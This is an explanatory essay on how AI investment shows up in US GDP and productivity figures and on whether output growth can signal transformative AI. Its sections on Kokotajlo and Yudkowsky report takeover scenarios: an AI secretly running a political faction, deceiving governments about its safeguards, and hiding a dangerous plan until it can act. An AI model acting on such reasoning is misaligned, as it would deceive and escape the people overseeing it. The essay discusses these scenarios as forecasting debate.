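Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose about 1.1% in those three months, a pace that would add up to 4.3% over a year. The rate also swung widely in 2025, when it was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Forecasts cited in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2026 at about 2.9%.

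Labour productivity has looked stronger, especially in the newest quarter. The figures below, from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), cover businesses outside farming.

| Period | Labour productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

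The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020. BLS had first estimated it at 3.6%, and quarterly productivity growth is too erratic to reveal much about a trend. Over the whole year, productivity grew 2.4%, barely faster than its average since the end of 2019. ChatGPT came out almost three years into that period, so if AI has sped up productivity growth since then, it has mostly offset a slowdown from other causes.

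Business output rose 2.6% over the year and hours worked rose 0.2%, so labour productivity grew about 2.4%. Total factor productivity (TFP) presumably grew less, because firms also added equipment. Workers received about 53% of income, so if capital grew 3%, TFP growth was 2.6 − (0.53 × 0.2) − (0.47 × 3) = 1.1%. If a data-centre boom pushed capital growth to 4%, TFP growth would be only 0.6%, with the same labour productivity growth. An investment boom can therefore raise labour productivity without any improvement in how efficiently firms use their workers and equipment.

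TFP can also be misleading, because when orders are strong, firms run their machines for longer and get more work out of each paid hour. This raises TFP until orders weaken. Economists try to remove this effect by adjusting TFP for utilisation, or how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. The adjustment matters most in quarters like the third quarter of 2026, when output jumped and hours didn't change.

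### How a data centre enters GDP

AI can raise GDP by adding to demand or to supply. A company that builds a data centre adds to demand, even if no one ever finds a good use for the computers. AI adds to supply when, for example, a law firm uses those computers to handle more cases with the same staff. Forecasts of explosive growth are about supply, but most of AI's visible effect on GDP so far has come through demand.

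Statisticians calculate GDP from spending by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. Data-centre buildings, servers and software all count as investment, so if a company spends $1 billion on them for a site in Ohio, the full $1 billion is recorded as investment.

| | Investment | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power supply, from American firms | $150 million | 0 | $150 million |
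| American equipment | $100 million | 0 | $100 million |
| Foreign chips and servers | $600 million | $600 million | 0 |
| American software | $150 million | 0 | $150 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $600 million | $400 million |

Statisticians subtract imported chips when they calculate GDP because the investment figure includes them, even though they were made abroad and aren't part of American production. The subtraction doesn't mean that buying a foreign chip makes the country poorer. If a chip arrives in one quarter and goes into a data centre in the next, it first counts as an addition to inventories, which is also investment.

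Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the company builds one such data centre every year, GDP is $400 million higher each year than it would have been, but growth is higher only in the first year. Companies now plan to spend more than $1 trillion on data centres, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper by Carollo and colleagues. Even spending on that scale would stop adding to growth once it levelled off.

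### How much of recent growth comes from building data centres

The national accounts have no line for AI, so researchers have to estimate its contribution to GDP growth. Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of software, data-centre construction, power facilities and computer equipment, calculating each as the category's share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. They then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Because the accounts don't separate computers that firms import from those that households import, the researchers multiply the trade figures by the share of capital goods in all trade in capital and consumer goods.

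They find that these categories added meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, with software and computer equipment adding the most. But imports offset much of the gain in quarters when they rose sharply.

The method has errors in both directions. Its categories include accounting software, office computers and power lines to ordinary factories. Company accounts have the same problem. Amazon invests more than any other big technology company, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, because it also owns many warehouses. Soto and colleagues probably also subtract too few imports, because firms buy nearly all imported servers, whatever share of other imported goods they buy. But they leave out communication equipment, some of which goes into data centres.

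In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy with and without the data-centre boom. The boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly $90 billion a year, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Rising AI share prices also made people wealthier, and they spent some of the gain. Adding that effect brings the total to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

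Unlike adding up categories, a simulation can also account for what the economy would have done otherwise. The economy was already near full employment, so extra demand from AI raised interest rates, which discouraged other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes weaker housing investment as offsetting the data-centre boom for now. If a builder builds a data centre instead of an apartment block, the data centre counts as a contribution to growth in the accounts, although total construction hasn't changed. Furman warns that his result comes from a single model, and it leaves out any effect of AI on productivity.

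The 0.3% and 0.6% refer to the level of GDP, so even if the whole effect had arrived in one year, it would have raised that year's growth by at most 0.6 percentage points. BEA's ordinary revisions are not much smaller. In November 2026, for example, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, which increased the estimated level of GDP by about 0.2%.

AI's share of growth can sound much more dramatic, because the denominator is a growth rate that is sometimes close to zero. Suppose AI investment contributes half a percentage point to growth before imports, and imports cancel 60% of that, as in the Ohio example, leaving a net contribution of 0.2 percentage points.

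| Quarter | GDP growth (annual rate) | AI's share before subtracting imports | AI's share after subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2% | 250% | 100% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 12% | 5% |

The same contribution could support a headline that AI was the only thing keeping the economy growing, or one that it hardly mattered.

The official figures for the third quarter of 2026 show a similar difference for the whole economy. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at a 5.8% rate, 1.5 percentage points faster than GDP. Higher imports and lower exports explain part of the difference, although many of the imports were unrelated to AI.

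American factories have so far expanded very little in response to the investment boom. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that nearly all the new capacity is in industries that make computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which account for about 3% of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. If machines were already building more machines at the rate that explosive growth requires, it should show up in these industries.

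### What prices suggest

Prices help distinguish extra demand, which raises them, from extra supply, which lowers them. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for software and for things data centres need, such as memory chips. They say these increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, drew the same distinction in a speech in November. Schneider (2026), *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, quotes him as saying that the boom is now raising demand and inflation, and that productivity gains could lower prices only "in the future". Investors then expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again in December. It would have less reason to do so if it thought AI had already greatly expanded what the economy could produce.

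This is consistent with the fall in AI prices of about 94% a year that Korinek and McKelvey estimated. A given level of AI performance can become much cheaper while the memory chips it runs on become more expensive, because developers find ways to do more with each chip. Buyers have also wanted far more AI as it has become cheaper.

Statisticians may be understating growth slightly because of how they measure software prices. Carollo and colleagues suggest that some of the increase in software prices reflects new AI features, which should count as better quality and not as inflation. Software is about 2% of GDP, so if statisticians missed a 10% improvement in all software, they would understate growth by 0.2 percentage points.

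### Whether AI is raising productivity yet

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the rise mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. The yearly figures still support their conclusion, since growth over the past year was almost the same as the average since 2019.

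They don't expect this to last. They think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity, and that growth may pick up over the next several years as companies finish their data centres and workers learn to use the technology.

Limited use is the simplest explanation for the small effect. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, and that AI companies now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI, and the share answering yes has been rising, especially among larger firms. A firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI would answer yes, but so would one where a manager used a chatbot to edit an email.

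Soto and colleagues tested whether productivity had accelerated where AI should matter most by sorting industries into three groups according to how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group contains information, finance, and professional and business services, while the least exposed includes construction, utilities, transport, and hotels and restaurants. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. An AI boom should have widened the gap between their growth rates.

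Studies of individual workers have found much larger gains. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that analysts at Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship across the economy. Both findings can easily be true. If jobs that make up 3% of all work became 30% more productive, the economy could produce the same output with 0.7% less labour. This one-time gain would be hard to see in statistics that BLS revises by more than a percentage point.

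### Signs that the gains may be starting

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector publishes software and runs data centres, so gains from AI are likely to appear there first. But it also produces much of the AI, and rapid growth at companies that sell AI doesn't show that their customers have become more productive. The sector is also only about a twentieth of GDP, so if its productivity grew five percentage points faster than before, national growth would rise by about a quarter of a point.

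BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) look for effects across industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. They find in their main model that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs industries need. An alternative model gives less robust results.

Furman believes AI has begun to increase supply slightly. He says the signs are visible "if you squint", but debatable and not large. Carollo and colleagues also think any effect so far is small, and differ from Furman mainly on whether it is large enough to notice.

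BLS found that productivity at corporations outside finance rose 5.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about twice as fast as in business as a whole. Economists who think AI is already raising productivity could reasonably cite this figure, since these companies include many of the heaviest users of AI. But BEA calculates their output by adding up wages, profits and other incomes, and their profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. Such a surge in profits raises measured productivity unless the price index removes it. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the same period.

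The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, although its effects aren't clear in national data. Pethokoukis accepts in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (2026) that AI has played little part in the recent productivity upturn, and expects businesses to be eager to tell everyone when it does. That eagerness is a reason to discount what they say, because a company that has spent heavily on AI wants its investors to believe the money is paying off, whether or not it is.

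Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, is more optimistic about the future. He said in a speech that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and sustain growth "substantially higher than the long-run average" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). He also warned that the investment might disappoint and bring down share prices. In Furman's model, losing both the data-centre boom and the stock gains would lower GDP by about as much as the two had raised it.

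### Effects on jobs

AI could also change employment in ways that GDP doesn't reveal. If American firms used AI instead of hiring 1.6 million office workers over three years, without laying anyone off, the unfilled jobs would equal about 1% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs.

This would be a large social change but would affect the growth figures only modestly. If AI did all the work of the people firms didn't hire and total output stayed the same, output per worker would be about 1% higher and would have grown about 0.3 percentage points a year faster. GDP wouldn't rise unless those people produced something elsewhere.

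Economists would also find it hard to attribute such a gap to AI, because they would have to estimate how many people firms would have hired without it. They could extend the trend from before the pandemic, but trends also change for reasons other than AI. Interest rates had risen steeply by 2023, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so hiring might have slowed anyway.

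Research on how AI has affected jobs so far is mixed. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects younger workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Carollo and colleagues also find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effect on the labour market as small. By contrast, Highfill and Samuels find in their main model that AI is associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews recent studies and finds the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

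Workers' share of business income fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. Replacing workers with AI would lower this share, but rising profits for any other reason would too. Syverson had already found wages falling as a share of income long before generative AI.

### Which explanation fits

The data give little sign that official statistics are missing explosive growth. Nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026. For real GDP to have grown 30%, prices would have had to fall at a rate of 18% a year instead of rising by about 2%, and buyers would surely have noticed. BEA's separate estimate of national income, adjusted for inflation, grew 4.4%, almost the same as real GDP, so the spending figures don't appear to be missing a large amount of income.

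A smaller error is quite possible. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a price cut can look like a fall in output. Productivity might be growing 3% a year instead of the measured 2.4%. That would matter to the Federal Reserve, but growth would still be about a tenth of the explosive rate.

There is also little evidence yet that the way GDP weights goods is obscuring a transformation. For that to happen, AI would have to make many things abundant, and people would have to shift their spending to scarcer ones. But spending on AI has risen quickly, and output of most other goods hasn't soared. Manufacturing output rose only 0.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Free chatbots provide benefits that GDP leaves out, but even the highest survey estimates of these benefits would add only about 0.2 percentage points to recent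 growth.

The evidence best fits the view that most of AI's economic gains have not yet arrived. Investment has come first, and most firms still use AI lightly. Soto and colleagues call this a "buildout phase". They also note that general-purpose technologies have usually taken years to raise measured productivity, partly because firms' spending on reorganisation goes uncounted at first (the J-curve). Light use by most firms is enough to explain why AI hasn't transformed national output, without a special theory of mismeasurement.

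These data can't show whether the gains are delayed or will never come. The figures for 2026 could look exactly the same if AI ends up raising productivity by only a few per cent in total. Soto and colleagues stress that fitting AI into a firm's own systems is often costly and that the cost is hard to measure.

The figures also can't show how well the statistics would work in an economy that AI had broadly automated, because no such economy has existed. AI spending was about 0.7% of American GDP in 2025, so even a very bad price index for AI could cause only a small error. The larger risk is the error in the lawyers' contracts example, which equals the share of spending that AI takes over. If AI took over services worth a fifth of spending in a year, the error could be about 20 percentage points, and BEA has never had to measure an economy changing that fast.

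## What to measure if GDP is the wrong gauge

Forecasters use economic growth to judge what AI can do, as well as to predict how wealthy people will become. Some have defined the arrival of very powerful AI by how much faster output grows. If growth turns out to be a poor sign of AI's abilities, people who wait for faster growth before they prepare could be too late.

### Milestones defined by output

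In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI with an unprecedentedly large impact, whatever form it takes. To make this measurable, she defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850.

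Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. It therefore describes AI's potential effect on growth, which may differ from its actual effect. If governments banned AI from most work, transformative AI could exist while GDP grew 3% a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses output to define the speed of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicts a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which is slow only compared with doubling in one year. The research group AI Impacts notes that in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

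*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still fail Christiano's test. Suppose AI makes up 1% of world output and quadruples every year at constant prices, while everything else grows 3% a year. World output then grows 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. The takeoff counts as fast because output rises only 79% in the four years before the year in which it more than doubles, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

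The definition is also awkward for people who expect very powerful AI soon. If world output first doubled within a year in 2031, a slow takeoff would require output to have doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. Growth would have to average 19% a year from next month, compared with about 3% now.

### Kokotajlo's argument that growth could come too late

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks GDP growth is a bad guide to both the timing and the speed of AI's effects. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that someone trying to prevent a catastrophe cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. By then, AI systems might have seized power, or people might have made mistakes they can no longer correct. He thinks people are more likely to lose influence gradually than in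 a single day.

He then argues that faster growth would result from AI's abilities, because he sees no other technology likely to speed up the world economy within about twenty years. A loss of control to AI would also result from its abilities. But the two events may require different abilities, which may take different lengths of time to have their effects. Treating growth as an early warning assumes that both the abilities and the delays roughly match.

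Kokotajlo gives several reasons why humans could lose control to AI before economic growth speeds up. New abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a single system costing $1 million a day might be enough to secretly run a political faction. Growth also requires companies to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, which could take years. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

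If a dangerous AI's only serious opponents were a small group of researchers, it could win without conquering anything, by persuading governments that its safeguards worked. People could also cause the point of no return themselves, for example by using AI propaganda that ruined public debate. If rival superpowers kept their best AI secret, the technology for faster growth could exist without anyone selling it.

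One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some extra growth should come before a disaster. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not accelerate noticeably until AI can do about 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do enough to make a takeover possible. The 30% figure is illustrative, and nobody knows which tasks a takeover would require.

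Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already too late by then for other societies to prevent European dominance, although the Industrial Revolution is usually dated to 1760 and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700, citing population figures. Population is a reasonable stand-in for output before industrialisation.

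| Period | Population growth a year, UK | Population growth a year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast for the time. Growth at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE would have multiplied the population about 4,000-fold, while standard estimates of the increase are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that 1700 was the first date at which an observer would have recognised a new era of growth, and that the point of no return had passed by then. But he conceded that the example is weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and decisive events. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better gauge than world output, because growth should speed up there first.

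### Christiano's case for output as a barometer

Christiano argues that a cruder version of any technology is easier to build, and that a cruder version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact. Very powerful AI should therefore arrive before incredibly powerful AI, and companies would use the weaker systems to make money, which would raise growth.

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that economic growth would be a good indicator of AI's other effects. He reasoned that if a company could raise money to train AI capable of taking over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier to train AI that would only transform it, and earned enormous profits during those six months. He also expected the weaker AI to provide almost as much military power.

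Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are a big exception, since they arrived without a gradual build-up of weaker versions. Critics also cite chimpanzees, which closely resemble humans but have had far less impact. He thinks this comparison is weak because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every version useful.

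Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thinks small technical differences can produce large differences in impact. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average and grows if it produces 1.001. Likewise, an AI that could hide 95% of a dangerous plan would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it could act.

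Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from affecting GDP much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. He predicts growth of perhaps 5% a year until the world ends abruptly. Christiano replies that AI will become quicker to deploy as it improves, so AI that spreads fairly quickly will come before AI that spreads almost instantly.

Christiano and Kokotajlo agree that AI's abilities will improve before growth does, but they disagree about whether companies can put each generation of AI to work before a much better one replaces it. In a later review of the 2020 essay, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano was still unconvinced and expected AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier technologies. If Christiano is right, companies could speed up the economy within months.

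Events since 2020 support Kokotajlo's view that economic growth lags behind AI progress. He had heard people argue that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. World output grew about 3% in 2025. Anyone who judged AI by growth would have concluded that it was progressing slowly, when in fact it went from writing passable paragraphs to completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Most firms still use AI lightly, which fits Kokotajlo's view that the economy absorbs new abilities slowly.

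But the same years support part of Christiano's case. Imperfect AI has been used outside laboratories and has been valuable enough to attract huge investment. The main dispute is about which of two events will come first, and as far as anyone can tell, neither has happened yet.

A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* suggests separating slow takeoffs with large economic effects from those without. Kokotajlo would drop growth from the definition. He would call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, smaller AI failures had served as warnings, the public was worried, many different groups had powerful AI, the AI systems were varied, and the world had already become strange. These conditions are much more useful than a growth rate to people preparing for AI, but observers could easily disagree about whether the world had met them.

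### Energy, chips and armies

Erdil and Besiroglu say they care about world output mainly as a sign of people's ability to reshape the physical world. They list military strength alongside energy use and chip production as things that could grow explosively even if a preference for human services kept GDP growth low. They also think that a failure of the statistics to capture explosive growth would be no reason to stop preparing for it.

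Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how quickly humanity is consuming the universe's resources. It would detect a boom in which machines build more machines, whatever happened to prices or spending shares. New goods and the order in which they arrive can distort real GDP but not energy use.

Data centres can inflate figures for total energy use, as they can for electricity, and those figures miss most improvements in services. Americans use less energy per person than in the 1970s, although real GDP per person has more than doubled. Energy figures would also miss Kokotajlo's $1 million-a-day political adviser. Even if the whole $1 million went on electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the system would use about 0.01% of the world's electricity.

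Chip production, measured as total computing power, is a more direct gauge of how much AI the world can run. It would rise before most economic effects appeared. But it leaves out better software, which can make the same chips far more capable, and it doesn't show how people use the chips. Computing power grew enormously for half a century without speeding up economic growth, so a surge in chip production alone would be weak evidence of an economic transformation.

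Military strength is closer to what worries Kokotajlo, but it has no agreed unit. Defence spending is a poor substitute, because it wouldn't change if AI made an army twice as effective on the same budget. Governments also have good reason to hide their most important advances.

### AI-sector accounts and share prices

A satellite account for AI, or the separate "AI GDP" that Korinek and McKelvey propose, would measure how fast the industry was growing even when other firms used up its output. It would help identify when a small sector had become large enough to affect the rest of the economy, as in the example where AI starts at 1% of world output.

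Such an account would measure little of what AI's customers achieved, and it could miss systems that a laboratory or government kept for its own use. Its real growth rate would depend on how statisticians compared one model with the next. Even its nominal figures could be wrong, because AI supply chains cross borders. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the official figures have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Nvidia designs chips but other companies manufacture them, which makes it harder for statisticians to work out where the income belongs.

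Epoch AI thinks the gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028. An error of that size would be serious for a central bank, but far smaller than the 27 points needed to hide 30% growth. An AI account that traced the income from each chip to the country where companies earned it would also help correct GDP.

Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better gauge than world output, though he has reservations about it. Share prices respond within minutes and reflect profits that investors expect years from now, so they could rise well before AI spreads through the economy. They can also rise because investors are too optimistic or expect a company to face little competition.

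Share prices are a much worse warning of disaster. Suppose investors in a company worth $100 billion come to believe that AI has a 20% chance of making it ten times as valuable, a 20% chance of destroying it along with everything else, and a 60% chance of leaving its value unchanged. The shares are then worth (0.2 × $1,000 billion) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.6 × $100 billion) = $260 billion. The price has risen 2.6-fold even though the chance of catastrophe has gone from zero to 20%.

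### Labour's share of income

If machines replaced workers, more income should go to the owners of machines. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would robustly lower labour's share of income as well as raise growth. This share is the ratio of two sums of money, so it needs no deflator or quality adjustment. Statistical agencies already publish it.

But AI could transform production without lowering labour's share of income. If machines made nearly everything cheaply and people spent most of their money on human carers, teachers and athletes, wages would make up a large part of national income. In models where tasks are poor substitutes for one another and a few always need people, labour's share rises towards 100% as machine output grows without limit, so a policy triggered by a fall in that share would never take effect.

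Workers could also be much better or worse off when wages are a low share of income. Suppose wages fall from 60% of an economy's income to 18%. Total wages would triple if that income grew tenfold over the same period, but would fall by 70% if it didn't grow.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP didn't show it, and labour's share of income would hardly have moved, because typists were a small part of the workforce. The number of people employed as typists would have shown it clearly. Employment by occupation is therefore useful to track alongside the labour share, though it would miss cases where people kept their job titles and AI did most of their work.

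### What people would pay to stay alive

Trammell and Jones propose measuring welfare by how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $1,370 to remove it. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL), and $13.7 million is the US Department of Transportation's latest figure.

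People might pay a lot because they expect a good life or because they have so much money that another dollar means little to them. Trammell and Jones write this as

VSL = W / m,

where W is the total benefit someone expects from the rest of their life and m is the benefit of one more dollar of spending. If economists knew how m changed, they could work out how W changed.

Interest rates provide that information. At an interest rate of 5%, a person can exchange $1 today for $1.05 next year. If they are content with how much they save, the two amounts must be worth the same to them. Suppose they also discount benefits by 1% for each year they have to wait. Then they must expect a dollar next year to bring about 4% less benefit than a dollar brings today. In general, m falls each year by the interest rate i minus the discount rate ρ, which gives

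growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i.

The formula uses nominal values, so it needs no measure of real consumption. If inflation adds three percentage points to both VSL growth and the interest rate, the increases cancel out. The formula also accounts for new goods, better health, political freedom and anything else that makes people value their lives more. Unlike real GDP, it doesn't depend on homothetic preferences.

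Trammell and Jones apply the formula to the United States with a discount rate of 1%.

| Period | Growth of VSL a year | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–60 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–70 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–80 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

At 2.3% a year, lifetime benefit grows about sevenfold over the whole period. A different way of estimating the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives about a fivefold increase. The usual method, which puts real consumption into a fixed formula for benefit, gives only a doubling.

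The estimates for separate periods are much harder to believe. Life probably didn't improve by 10% a year in the 1940s, or get about 20% worse between 1980 and 2024. The VSL figures up to 1980 come from a study of young men's wages, while the 2024 figure comes from the government. Trammell warns in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that joining such different estimates may reveal little about the trend.

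The result is also very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term government debt plus one percentage point, because investors accept a lower return on such debt, which is especially safe and easy to sell. Each further point lowers the growth of W by a point, which divides the total gain over 84 years by about 2.3. With a rate four points above the government rate, they find that lifetime benefit fell by more than half.

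People's willingness to pay for safety can change for other reasons too. Trammell mentions that they may fear death more because they have stopped believing in heaven, or may start to overestimate the danger of coal mining. Interest rates would also be a misleading measure of how m changed if savers had been preparing for disasters that never happened.

One advantage of W over GDP is that it includes the years people expect to live, so it would fall at once if people came to believe that AI would kill them within a decade. But it would reflect only dangers that people believed in, and researchers estimate the VSL too rarely to provide a timely warning. They often estimate it by comparing pay in dangerous and safe jobs, and that evidence would disappear if robots took over the dangerous ones. Today's data also make it hard to avoid an annual error of a few points, which could make a large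 improvement look like a decline.

Trammell doesn't expect any single number to replace GDP. He would use energy to measure resource consumption and the value of a statistical life (VSL) to measure well-being. He tentatively allows that real GDP might be a decent measure of how fast people feel the world is changing, if they pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

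### Policies triggered by an index

Governments could also write these measures into law. In his 2025 post on automation and new goods, Trammell suggests agreeing in advance on policies that take effect only if an economic index passes a set level. If AI speeds up most of the economy but not lawmaking, governments may have no time to respond after the fact.

Trammell's example is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, that starts to grow only if the share of income going to owners of capital passes 80%. People who expect AI to destroy wages could support it, and so could people who think it never will, since they would expect the policy to cost nothing. In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) similarly proposes a tax on company shares that would be triggered by an index of job disruption.

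Workers still receive 52.7% of American business income, so their share would have to fall by more than 30 percentage points to reach the 80% threshold. A threshold that high makes a false alarm unlikely, but many people could lose their jobs before the payments began. A lower threshold would help them sooner, but an ordinary rise in profits might trigger it. Statistical revisions also matter more near a threshold, and companies might relabel profits as pay to stay below it.

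A trigger also works only if the transformation takes the form its designers expected. If wages collapsed in many occupations while a few kinds of human work became very expensive, the capital share might never reach 80%. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analysed long-term scenarios with different combinations of faster productivity growth, inequality, job losses and a higher capital share, and concluded that policies that work well across many scenarios would be especially valuable. For example, a payment based on each person's own loss of income would not require anyone to pick the right national index.

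Trammell also proposes triggers for AI regulation, so that people who doubt AI will soon be powerful could agree to rules that apply only if it is. He thinks a well-chosen economic index might reflect AI's social and geopolitical importance better than the features of a particular model. Kokotajlo's argument is a strong objection to using an economic index for the worst risks. A basic income can wait until wages have fallen, because it is meant to repair that damage, but rules meant to prevent a loss of control over AI have to apply before the damage is done. It would be safer to base those rules on what AI systems can do in tests, even if the systems have barely affected the economy.
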